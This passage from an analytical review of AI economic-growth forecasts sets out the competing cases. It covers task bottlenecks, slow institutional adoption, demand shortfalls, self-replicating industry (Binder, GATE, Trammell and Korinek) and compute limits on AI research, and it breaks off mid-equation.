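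Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the speed. The post predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest case, and attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. It expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around 2030, while the model's slow calibration implies that they arrive in the 2040s or later.

Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that seem likely to still be done by people for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires. Bayesian Investor considers past automation a poor guide because each earlier machine did one job, whereas what an AI system learns at one task now carries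 over to others. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this carryover.

The argument requires machines to take over tasks much faster than they have in the past. To take over nine-tenths of the remaining human tasks within ten years, they would have to take over about a fifth of what is left every year, roughly 12 times the historical rate in private business and 5 times the rate in the computer industry.

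The theory of weak links does not rule out explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links, and they describe their two cases as extremes, with reality probably somewhere between them. This is a valid objection to using the private-business simulation as a forecast.

The positive forecast of 30 percent growth is less secure. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is a chart by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. These are computer tasks, and Bayesian Investor asserts that the trend will extend to physical work. The post describes the remaining obstacles in robotics as mostly ordinary hardware engineering, but ordinary engineering can take a long time. Jones's slides give the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research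 agency, held a driverless race in 2005.

Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. That holds only if machines can quickly produce more of whatever is scarce next. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the later limits, and while energy is short, a low σ would hold output back just as it does when labour is short.

### Working around scarce tasks

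Firms can try to ease a bottleneck. Coey argues that they would aim their research at the tasks holding them back, because solving those earns the most, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model each new idea helps across all tasks. AI might also help people do the scarce tasks faster without replacing them. For example, a nurse with a good diagnostic assistant could see more patients. The model leaves this out, because in it a computer never makes a person better at a task the person still does.

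Firms have always had an incentive to remove bottlenecks, so the historical rate of automation already includes its effects. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. To speed up automation, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be, which is plausible for research and less obvious for electrical wiring. The point about nurses is harder to answer. In the simulations, people improve by only half a percent a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose partly by introspection. If AI raised that to 3 percent, the weakest links would improve faster than the whole economy does today.

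A firm can also drop a task. A builder who can't find electricians could use factory-made walls with the cables already inside. The model allows new ways to do a task, such as tilling soil with an ox and later a tractor instead of by hand, but no task ever leaves the list. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, and report that it gave many of the same predictions.

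The simplest rearrangement is to move the workers whom AI replaces into other jobs. The formula for infinite automation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which in effect assumes that these workers stop working. Suppose instead that they move to the remaining human jobs and are as productive there as the people already doing them. Suppose also that cognitive work, other human work and machines each make up a third of the economy, and that σ is 0.3.

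| What adjusts after AI takes over all cognitive work | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 19% |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | 48% |
| The stock of machines also grows in line with output | 169% |

The 19 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what automating cognitive work would eventually do. An increase of 169 percent is almost one and a half doublings, and it would be dramatic if it came within a few years. This larger figure does not undermine the simulations, which already let workers change tasks and the stock of machines grow. But the simulations move workers instantly and at no cost. In practice, training an office worker as an electrician takes years, and building more machines takes factories that someone has to finance and construct first.

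## The case that adoption and demand set the pace

In weak-link simulations, firms switch to a machine as soon as it costs less than a worker, and someone buys whatever the economy produces. Many economists who are optimistic about AI itself doubt both assumptions. They expect a fast capability takeoff but a slow impact takeoff, because hospitals, ministries and ordinary firms take years to change how they work.

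### Approval capacity and slow sectors

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (February 2025), Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

To put numbers on his drug example, suppose companies come up with 100 promising drugs a year, clinical trials and regulators can assess 50 of them, and a tenth of those pass.

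| | Candidates | Assessed | Share that pass | New drugs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| AI finds ten times more candidates | 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| AI also helps choose which to test | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Assessment capacity also doubles | 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Having ten times as many candidates does not by itself produce more drugs, because 950 of them now wait or are dropped. Better selection helps, but even perfect selection could not produce more than 50 drugs a year without more capacity. Some delays also don't depend on capacity, since a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

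Cowen expects similar trouble in the large part of the economy that governments run or subsidise. He tells doubters from the AI industry to sit in on a university faculty senate meeting. He also thinks that people will soon be the weakest members of teams that combine people and AI, so a smarter model will add little. That argument does not apply where AI can do the whole job alone.

Other writers also expect slow change in some large sectors. Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, finds that AI and robots can most easily replace workers in industries such as finance, and have less scope to do so in big employers such as health and agriculture. *Heretical thoughts on AI* by Eli Dourado puts more of the blame on regulation. It argues that land-use rules, obstacles to energy and transport projects, and expensive clinical trials kept growth low despite computers and the internet, and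 that better AI models won't remove them.

### From invention to diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known general account of these delays in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" is a comparison with electricity and the internet, so they do expect large effects, but over decades. They separate four stages:

- Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
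- Innovation: companies turn the methods into products that work reliably for a particular purpose.
- Adoption: individual people and firms decide to use the products.
- Diffusion: use spreads through the economy, while organisations, habits and laws change around it.

AI benchmarks mostly measure invention, and faster invention does little to shorten the later stages. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines. Cowen puts the delay for electricity at up to forty years, though he expects AI to spread faster.

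Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Hospitals that went through this will reasonably test the next tool for longer.

New feats by AI in mathematics or programming are weak evidence against this account, because it concerns what happens after AI gains such abilities. It would be much stronger evidence against the account if a large share of firms reorganised their work around AI within two or three years.

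### Wide but shallow use

So far most firms seem not to have done so. Economists told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve that firms set the pace of AI adoption and that use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (November 2026).

Shallow use helps explain why large savings on single tasks have so little effect on the whole economy. The June 2026 annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, notes that studies of particular tasks often find time savings of 20 to 50 percent. But estimates of the long-run gain in aggregate productivity growth tend to be below 1 percent. If AI saves 30 percent of the time on tasks that fill a tenth of the working week, it frees 3 percent of working time. If firms take ten years to introduce it everywhere, productivity rises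 by about 0.3 percent a year.

Firms may also have to pay for AI long before they gain from it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which firms first make large investments in reorganisation that the statistics miss. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five from production to redesigning its processes. Measured productivity falls by 5 percent, because nobody counts the new processes as output. If the redesign works, productivity might be 15 percent above its old level three years later. Measured productivity can therefore be disappointing in the first years whether or not the redesign eventually succeeds.

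Kristina McElheran and colleagues found such a curve among US manufacturers in a 2025 study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, especially older ones, while those that had adopted it before 2017 grew faster over time. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and cover AI in physical production. Setting up a chatbot subscription takes far less time than installing AI in a factory, but rebuilding a claims department around AI agents may not be much faster.

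Business use hasn't grown steadily either. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* described a pause in adoption and concluded that the economic benefits would come more slowly, and at greater cost, than investors assumed. It was published no later than April 2026, and the models on sale have improved a lot since. Anthropic's revenue rose more than twelvefold in a year, so customers can increase their spending on AI very quickly, but revenue doesn't measure how much they have changed the way they work.

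### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

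They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year, while someone who expects them to be ten times as rich is predicting 16.6 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must then average 6 percent a year for incomes to double by year 15, or 25 percent for them to rise tenfold.

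Nothing in standard growth theory rules this out. Moll and Imas show that a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can produce an explosion. But they argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
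- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and development, and technology grows explosively.

Economy-wide automation is a very strong assumption, because any sectors that stay slow hold down total growth. If half the economy grows by 1 percent a year, the other half has to grow by 19 percent for the total to reach 10 percent. This holds only while people spend half their money on the fast-growing half. If its prices fall so far that its share of spending drops to a quarter, the same two growth rates give a total of only 5.5 percent. The rest of the money would go to things that AI hasn't fully automated. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, goods that people value for the human relationship, and scarce physical inputs.

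The assumption about cyber incidents is easier to satisfy than it looks, because attacks that cost a steady 1 percent of output a year would lower the level of GDP but not its growth rate. To slow growth for long, the share of output lost would have to keep rising.

If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. They probably aren't independent, since an AI that could automate research would also be better at automating everything else. Requiring all five may also be too strict, because an economy in which machines build more machines might grow at double-digit rates for a while without explosive progress in technology.

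A research institute at Anthropic has published scenarios with a similar range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models 2026 to 2030, with AI displacing workers who then search for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth.

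### A bet on US growth through 2033

Moll has also bet money on the question. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. The terms exclude rebounds from a recession and count only humans as people, in case official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

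At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent. This suggests that the fast-growth side puts the chance of fast growth above 20 percent and the other side puts it below, but it doesn't show how far above or below. The 20 percent figure is a rough guide, because $40,000 would be worth less to someone in a country that had just become much richer.

The bet is a poor test of the 4 to 5 percent baseline. If growth rose to 12 percent in 2030 and stayed there, Moll and Imas would have been wrong about double-digit growth, but Moll would still win. The fast-growth side could also win without a takeoff by Christiano's definition, since one year of 15 percent growth is far short of a doubling in four years.

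### How a shrinking consumer market could stop automation

A separate line of research examines the assumption that someone buys the output. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in an October BIS working paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, that large-scale automation would raise the share of investment in output and could leave AI innovation with too little return from a shrinking consumer market. The BIS annual report had described a model with this mechanism in June.

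The model has workers and capital owners. AI can take over a growing share of tasks, which moves income from workers, who spend most of their income, to owners, who invest more of theirs. In the invented economy below, workers spend all their income, while owners spend a quarter of theirs and invest the rest.

| | Output | Labour share | Workers' spending | Owners' spending | Consumer market | Investment |
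|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Some automation | 150 | 30% | 45 | 26 | 71 | 79 |
| More automation | 200 | 10% | 20 | 45 | 65 | 135 |

Output doubles, but the consumer market ends up smaller because investment rises from 30 percent of output to about two-thirds.

The smaller market then reduces the return on innovation. Suppose a new product costs 0.68 to develop and would earn its inventor 1 percent of consumer spending. It's profitable in the first two rows, where it earns about 0.7, but loses money in the last, where it earns 0.65. Firms that expect this loss don't develop the product, so automation stalls even though the technology would work.

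The BIS model produces four outcomes, depending on how many tasks AI can automate and how heavily innovation relies on consumer demand. Growth can continue at 2 percent, rise permanently by a fixed amount, or explode. In the fourth outcome, consumer demand becomes the bottleneck, and growth rises at first but later falls below its old trend. The demand argument is therefore a better reason to expect a takeoff to stall than to expect it to start slowly.

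Interest rates might give some warning, but a rise alone would not distinguish the explosive case from the demand-bottleneck case. In the model, the natural rate of interest (roughly the rate that keeps an economy at full employment with stable inflation) rises in both cases, but in the demand-bottleneck case it then falls below its pre-AI level.

### When investment can replace consumers

In the invented economy above, total demand does not fall short, because owners invest whatever consumers do not spend. Investment could replace consumer demand if innovators can earn money from it. For example, an innovator can profit from selling a better robot to a robot factory without any household buying it. The investment market grows from 30 to 135 in the table while the consumer market shrinks. Spending on consumer innovation could then move to machines, chips and power plants.

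Owners would also have to keep placing orders. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) show how automation can reduce investment. It takes income from people who spend most of it, sales weaken, and firms respond by investing less. The economy can then slump even though it could produce more than before. They find that a central bank can turn this slump into a boom with expansionary policy, although AI worsens the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment.

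AI investment is now adding to demand. The BIS report forecasts that the five largest cloud companies will spend more than a trillion dollars on AI-related capital projects in 2025 and 2026 together, faster than their earnings can support. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, judge that AI's effects on demand are already large, while the size and timing of its effects on supply remain uncertain.

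Investment in data centres can't go on indefinitely unless someone eventually pays for what they produce. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, thinks that this depends on how strongly demand for computation responds to its price. If the price halves, customers have to buy at least twice as much for revenue to hold up. For decades, purchases have roughly doubled each time the price halved, which has kept spending on information technology at a roughly constant share of the economy. In November 2026, Quiggin leaned slightly towards the view that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and that most of the money invested in data centres would be lost.

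Falling demand need not slow automation by individual firms, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how they could automate too much. Suppose each of ten firms in a market can save $20,000 a year by automating one worker's job. The worker then spends less, which reduces the ten firms' combined profit by $24,000. The firm that automated the job bears only $2,400 of that loss, so it gains. But if all ten firms do the same, each ends up $4,000 worse off. The paper finds that neither new competitors nor spending by capital owners removes the problem. The BIS model concerns the decision to develop new technology, so firms could overuse the AI they already have and still refuse to pay for the next generation.

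Economies are unlikely to shrink as a result. A post on Imas's blog, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works through several models and concludes that negative growth would require unrealistically extreme conditions. Lost wages could still push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. Governments can counteract this, for instance by giving the public a stake in the capital, so a lasting shortage of buyers would be partly a failure of policy.

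### What could speed up adoption

AI may be able to do much of its own integration work. An AI agent can connect a new system to old databases, write the manual and answer the staff's questions. The more an AI resembles a new remote employee, the less a firm has to redesign before using it. But other delays limit the gain. If a project needs 12 months of software work, 6 of retraining and 6 of waiting for approval, AI that does the software work ten times faster cuts the total from 24 months to about 13.

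New firms can also replace those that won't change. If an entrant starts with 2 percent of a market and doubles its share every year, it has 64 percent after five years, even if no older firm reorganises. McElheran's finding that older factories suffered most makes this more plausible. But it doesn't answer Cowen well, because his slow sectors aren't ordinary markets, and nobody can easily start a rival hospital system, planning office or court. Competition there may consist of people avoiding the institution, as patients do when they ask a chatbot instead of waiting for a doctor.

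Competition between countries could weaken regulation. A government that fears losing a technological race has good reason to speed up permits for power plants, data centres and chip factories. The pressure is weaker in sectors where countries don't compete directly, such as housing and health care, which are among people's largest expenses. Few mayors, for example, will allow taller apartment buildings because a foreign city has done so.

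AI has also spread faster than earlier technologies. Pictet's *Surveying forecasts of AI's economic effects* reports that about 40 percent of Americans were using AI within 24 months of ChatGPT's launch, twice the rate for the internet over a similar period. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that user counts don't measure how much people use AI. They cite a 2024 survey in which a similar share of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

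That survey is now two years old, and shallow use can deepen more quickly than it could with electricity. A factory owner had to buy and install a better motor, but an AI company can improve the model behind an existing subscription overnight. A firm that has already connected the model to its systems gets the improvement without starting again.

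## The case that machines building machines bring fast growth

Growth could also speed up without an explosion in AI research. Today, investment can pay for more factories but not for more people to run them. If machines could do nearly all work, including making more machines, a country could expand its workforce by building more of them.

### Why extra machines would keep paying off

Suppose an economy starts with output of 100 a year and machines worth 300. Each year it invests 30 percent of its output in new machines, and 5 percent of its machines wear out. In the first year it adds 30 and loses 15, so its stock of machines grows by 5 percent.

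If the human workforce is fixed, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is one, and capital earns a third of income, 5 percent more machines raise output by only about 1.6 percent. Because wear grows in proportion to the number of machines while savings grow only in proportion to output, replacing worn-out machines eventually uses up all the savings, and growth stops. Economists call the cause diminishing returns to capital.

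If machines can do the workers' jobs too, 5 percent more machines means 5 percent more output, and the same happens the next year. Trammell and Korinek write the growth of the capital stock in this case as

growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

where *s* is the savings rate, *A* is yearly output per unit of capital and *d* is the depreciation rate.

| Who does the work | *A* | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
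|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed human workforce | 1/3, then falling | 100 | 113 | 122 |
| Machines | 1/3 | 100 | 163 | 265 |
| Machines that reproduce faster | 1 | 100 | 931 | 8,674 |

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. At roughly today's ratio of output to capital, *A*, the automated economy grows by 5 percent a year, which is fast for a rich country but a rate many poor countries have matched. It grows by 25 percent only if a machine produces output equal to its own value each year. If technology also raises *A* over time, growth accelerates.

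Trammell and Korinek point out that capital can multiply quickly as long as machines can make capital goods without people, even if machines don't replace people everywhere. If care, teaching and other consumer services still need workers, the cost disease may slow the rise in people's consumption and living standards while the number of factories and robots soars.

### Automating production or automating research

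Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, if capital becomes a close enough substitute for labour. An elasticity of substitution between the two above one is sufficient.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect, because the supply of human labor would still limit the production of everything else, including the equipment researchers use. If ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated for the whole economy, automating research raises long-run technological growth from a third of the population's growth rate to a half. For a population growing by 1 percent a year, that is a rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. Trammell and Korinek accept that research feedback loops could be stronger if AI research has higher returns than human research.

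They also expect a temporary burst of faster growth. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. The burst might last long enough to produce machines that can do all other work, in which case the faster growth would be permanent.

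Rising wages could eventually lead to full automation even without such a burst. For example, a robot that can do any job might cost $200,000 a year to own and run, while a worker costs $70,000. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes cheaper than the worker after about 53 years. Full automation is therefore likely at some point, but this argument gives little indication of whether it will happen this century.

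### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, puts a date on such a transition by simulating AI development and the economy together. Its creators include Erdil and Besiroglu, so it isn't independent of their earlier review. The model has three parts:

- The AI development part turns money into effective compute. Spending goes to chips, to research on better chips and to research on better software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs improve only new ones.
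- The automation part turns effective compute into digital workers. Larger training runs let AI do a wider range of tasks, and the remaining computing power determines how many digital workers do them.
- The economic part combines digital workers, people and machines to produce output, some of which pays for more AI.

An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and each kind of investment to give a typical household the most satisfaction from consumption over time, with later years counting for less. Real investors have less information and keep only part of the benefits, so the planner's choices are closer to an ideal than to a forecast.

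Adjustment costs keep the planner from building everything at once. Under the default settings, adding 10 percent to the stock of ordinary capital in a year costs 5 percent more than the new capital is worth, and doubling the stock in a year costs 50 percent more. The costs rise more steeply for chips, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with their model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent. They then slowed the model down by assuming that investors underestimate the benefits of research tenfold, that investors think it as likely as not that AI will never get past 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers never find other jobs. Under these assumptions, world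 output still grew by 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

These rates look surprising after the weak-link estimates, because GATE also assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Its default elasticity is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Suppose AI labour became unlimited in 30 percent of tasks, all workers moved to the other 70 percent, and the stock of machines grew to match. Output would settle at about 2.5 times its original level with GATE's elasticity, and at about 1.7 times with an elasticity of 0.3. Growth of 20 percent a year at this stage can therefore continue only if AI keeps taking over more tasks. GATE assumes that it does, because in the model enough computing power eventually automates every task.

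The model has already failed one test. Its optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, because automating human labour sooner would be extremely valuable. That is many times what the BIS expects the largest cloud companies to spend over two years. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap, and they consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They still conclude that some economists' confidence that explosive growth won't happen is hard to justify.

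Epoch AI advises readers to use GATE for the general pattern, not for exact numbers. The model assumes that digital workers can replace people at any task, even without bodies. It therefore leaves out the robots that physical work would require, which matters especially to the argument about machines building machines. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster.

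### How fast industry could copy itself

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from the physical side instead. He assumes that AI and robots can do all work and that no other technology improves. He then asks how quickly the economy's equipment could produce more of itself, the quantity *A* stood for in the simple example.

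Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method in the 1930s. The data come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, shows how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

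In a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that an automated economy using 2017 production methods could double about once a year. The doubling time is 1.2 years if factories run as they would in a national emergency, with allowances for construction delays and costlier mining. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

The cost of robots and chips hardly affects the result because it is small compared with the value of the work they do. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a little over two years at today's factory hours. But the amount of computing needed to match a brain is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, and Binder accepts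 that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably.

Production could speed up by going back to older methods. Over the last 70 years, manufacturers have mostly saved labour by using more equipment, which makes sense when workers are expensive. If robots made labour cheap, the design of a 1947 steel mill, with many workers and little machinery, might be better. After adjusting for this and similar changes, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, though several of its adjustments are rough guesses.

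### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to grow that fast immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model of the transition, in which the existing economy gives a fixed share of its GDP each year to an autonomous industrial sector that reinvests everything it produces. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. This takes about five years if the share is 13 percent of GDP and about twelve years if it is 0.1 percent.

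The investment share matters so little because most of the new sector's growth comes from its own output. If capital is worth three years of output and the sector grows at a continuous rate of 60 percent a year, the time to double is

ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 / share) / 0.6

which gives 4.5 years at 13 percent and 12.5 years at 0.1 percent, close to Binder's figures. Each tenfold cut in investment costs a little under four years. Thirteen percent is about what the United States now spends on all physical capital, and most of that replaces things that have worn out. Diverting all of it would let the existing economy run down, but diverting half would delay the doubling by only about a year.

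A more detailed version covers 71 industries and holds consumption at its present level. In it, machinery and metals double within months, because their output is small compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest among the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand.

| Time for utilities output to reach | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
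|---|---|---|---|
| Factories run their present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Factories run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

If this output is a fair measure of the whole economy, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. With present working hours, output in the model takes at least about 1.3 years to double, so it never doubles within one year. With round-the-clock work, it eventually does, but by then it has more than quadrupled. Growth in either case would still easily pass the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

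This model starts when machines can already do everything, but some of the growth may come earlier. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could first direct human workers, raising physical output tenfold within a few years. It predicts that this industrial growth will start later than the acceleration in AI research and be slower at first.

### Construction time and chips

Building takes time even if labour is free. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. Binder expects robot crews to reduce the average delay for all capital to between 0.3 and 0.5 years. A delay of that length would still increase the time utilities take to double for the first time from 2.4 years to about four. With a delay of a full year and a savings rate of 30 percent, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

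Delays matter more the faster the economy grows. Suppose capital would double every 10 months if new equipment worked immediately. A half-year delay would raise the doubling time to 14 months, and a two-year delay would raise it to 22. Better technology can't fully make up for slow construction. Making the equipment twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with a two-year delay, doing so would only cut it from 22 months to 15.

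Chip production has some of the longest delays. One reader of the series argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to growth, because the industry is very complex and more spending may not speed it up. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of physical capital, and that a large enough industry can make up for long lead times by starting more factories at once. The reply is convincing for an economy that has already grown a large chip industry but less so for the first few years, and Binder admits to not having studied the question in detail. The transition model also has too few industries to show a shortage of one specialised kind of machine.

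### Energy, minerals and land

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that most objections would prevent explosive growth, but physical limits are among their reasons for not being confident about it. Trammell and Korinek note that human energy use is less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth's surface as sunlight, so it could double about twelve times before matching it. The amount of sunlight is less of a constraint on growth than the time needed to build the capacity to collect it.

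Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. That estimate may be optimistic, because the solar calculation includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this isn't enough.

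Minerals impose a weaker limit, since mining makes up only about 1 percent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is the most worrying case. Its ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. In an economy ten times as large, that share might fall to 0.15 percent, close to the point where the energy needed to extract the metal rises at least a hundredfold. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical uses.

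Land can't grow, so how much it limits growth depends on how important it is to production. Trammell and Korinek model an economy where land always earns a fixed share of income and machines can do all the work. Long-run growth then equals technological growth divided by land's share. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, a land share of 5 percent allows growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent before automation. A land share of 20 percent would allow only 5 percent. They put the present income share of all natural resources below 5 percent, and it isn't clearly rising.

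Natural resources' low share of income today is weaker evidence about an economy many times larger. If machines and natural resources are hard to substitute for each other, resource owners would collect a growing share of income as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually stop. GATE's default settings leave out natural resources, so its results can't help settle whether this would happen.

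### Whether machines can do all the work

A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder's calculation does assume full automation from the start. Binder regards forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, forecasts that full automation won't happen.

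Nearly full automation might be enough for fast growth for a while. If people still had to do one task in twenty, and all workers moved to those tasks, output could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it needed more workers. But the workers would need the right skills, and they would have very little time to train if the economy doubled every year.

Binder expects capable robots because an AI able to do every remote job could also control a machine. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so existing hardware can already do skilled work when it is controlled well. These examples show that robots could do many physical jobs, but not how reliably or cheaply a robot could install wiring in thousands of different buildings, since people used remote control mainly where nobody could safely or easily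 be present. Today's AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is far from running the mines, factories and building sites that the calculation requires.

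## Whether AI research can speed up without more computing power

Factories and power plants take years to build, so a takeoff within months would have to come from software alone, with better algorithms letting the same chips run more AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of tests they can run already limits progress, a million extra AI researchers would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

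### Two inputs to research

Research labour can replace some compute. A careful researcher may reject a bad idea before anyone tests it, or answer a question with a small experiment instead of a large one. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other.

The table shows research effort, as a multiple of its starting level, when labour is multiplied and compute stays fixed. The figures are based on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally at first.

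| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.89 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 30 | 325 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 35 | 3,200 | no limit |

Any elasticity (σ) below one limits research effort, but the limit varies enormously. At 0.21, the laboratory can increase its effort by at most 20 percent. At 0.89, it could in principle reach 325 times its original effort, which leaves room for a very fast takeoff. Whether σ is close to zero therefore matters more than whether it is slightly above or below one.

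### Four companies from 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI companies. They first use theory to ask under what conditions software progress would keep accelerating if AI could replace human researchers but compute stayed fixed.

- If σ is above one, the returns to research have to exceed one.
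- If σ is exactly one, the returns have to exceed one divided by labour's weight in research. With equal weights for labour and compute, that means returns above two.
- If σ is below one, ideas have to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

To estimate σ, they assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. This gives the equation

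ln(*K* / *H*) = σ × ln(*w* / *r*) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more of it per researcher, and it will buy a lot more if compute is a good replacement for people.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years come from financial statements, and Whitfill and Wu estimated most of the rest from job postings, visa records and salary websites. They priced compute at rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

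With a separate constant for each company, the estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34 or 0.66, depending on the method). On this estimate, labour can easily replace compute, and a shortage of chips would not stop AI research from speeding up.

Their second version starts from the idea that research on large models needs large experiments. It replaces research compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments that this compute can pay for. A company whose research compute equals that of one frontier training run can do one such experiment, or 1,000 if a test at a thousandth of the scale is just as informative. The equation becomes

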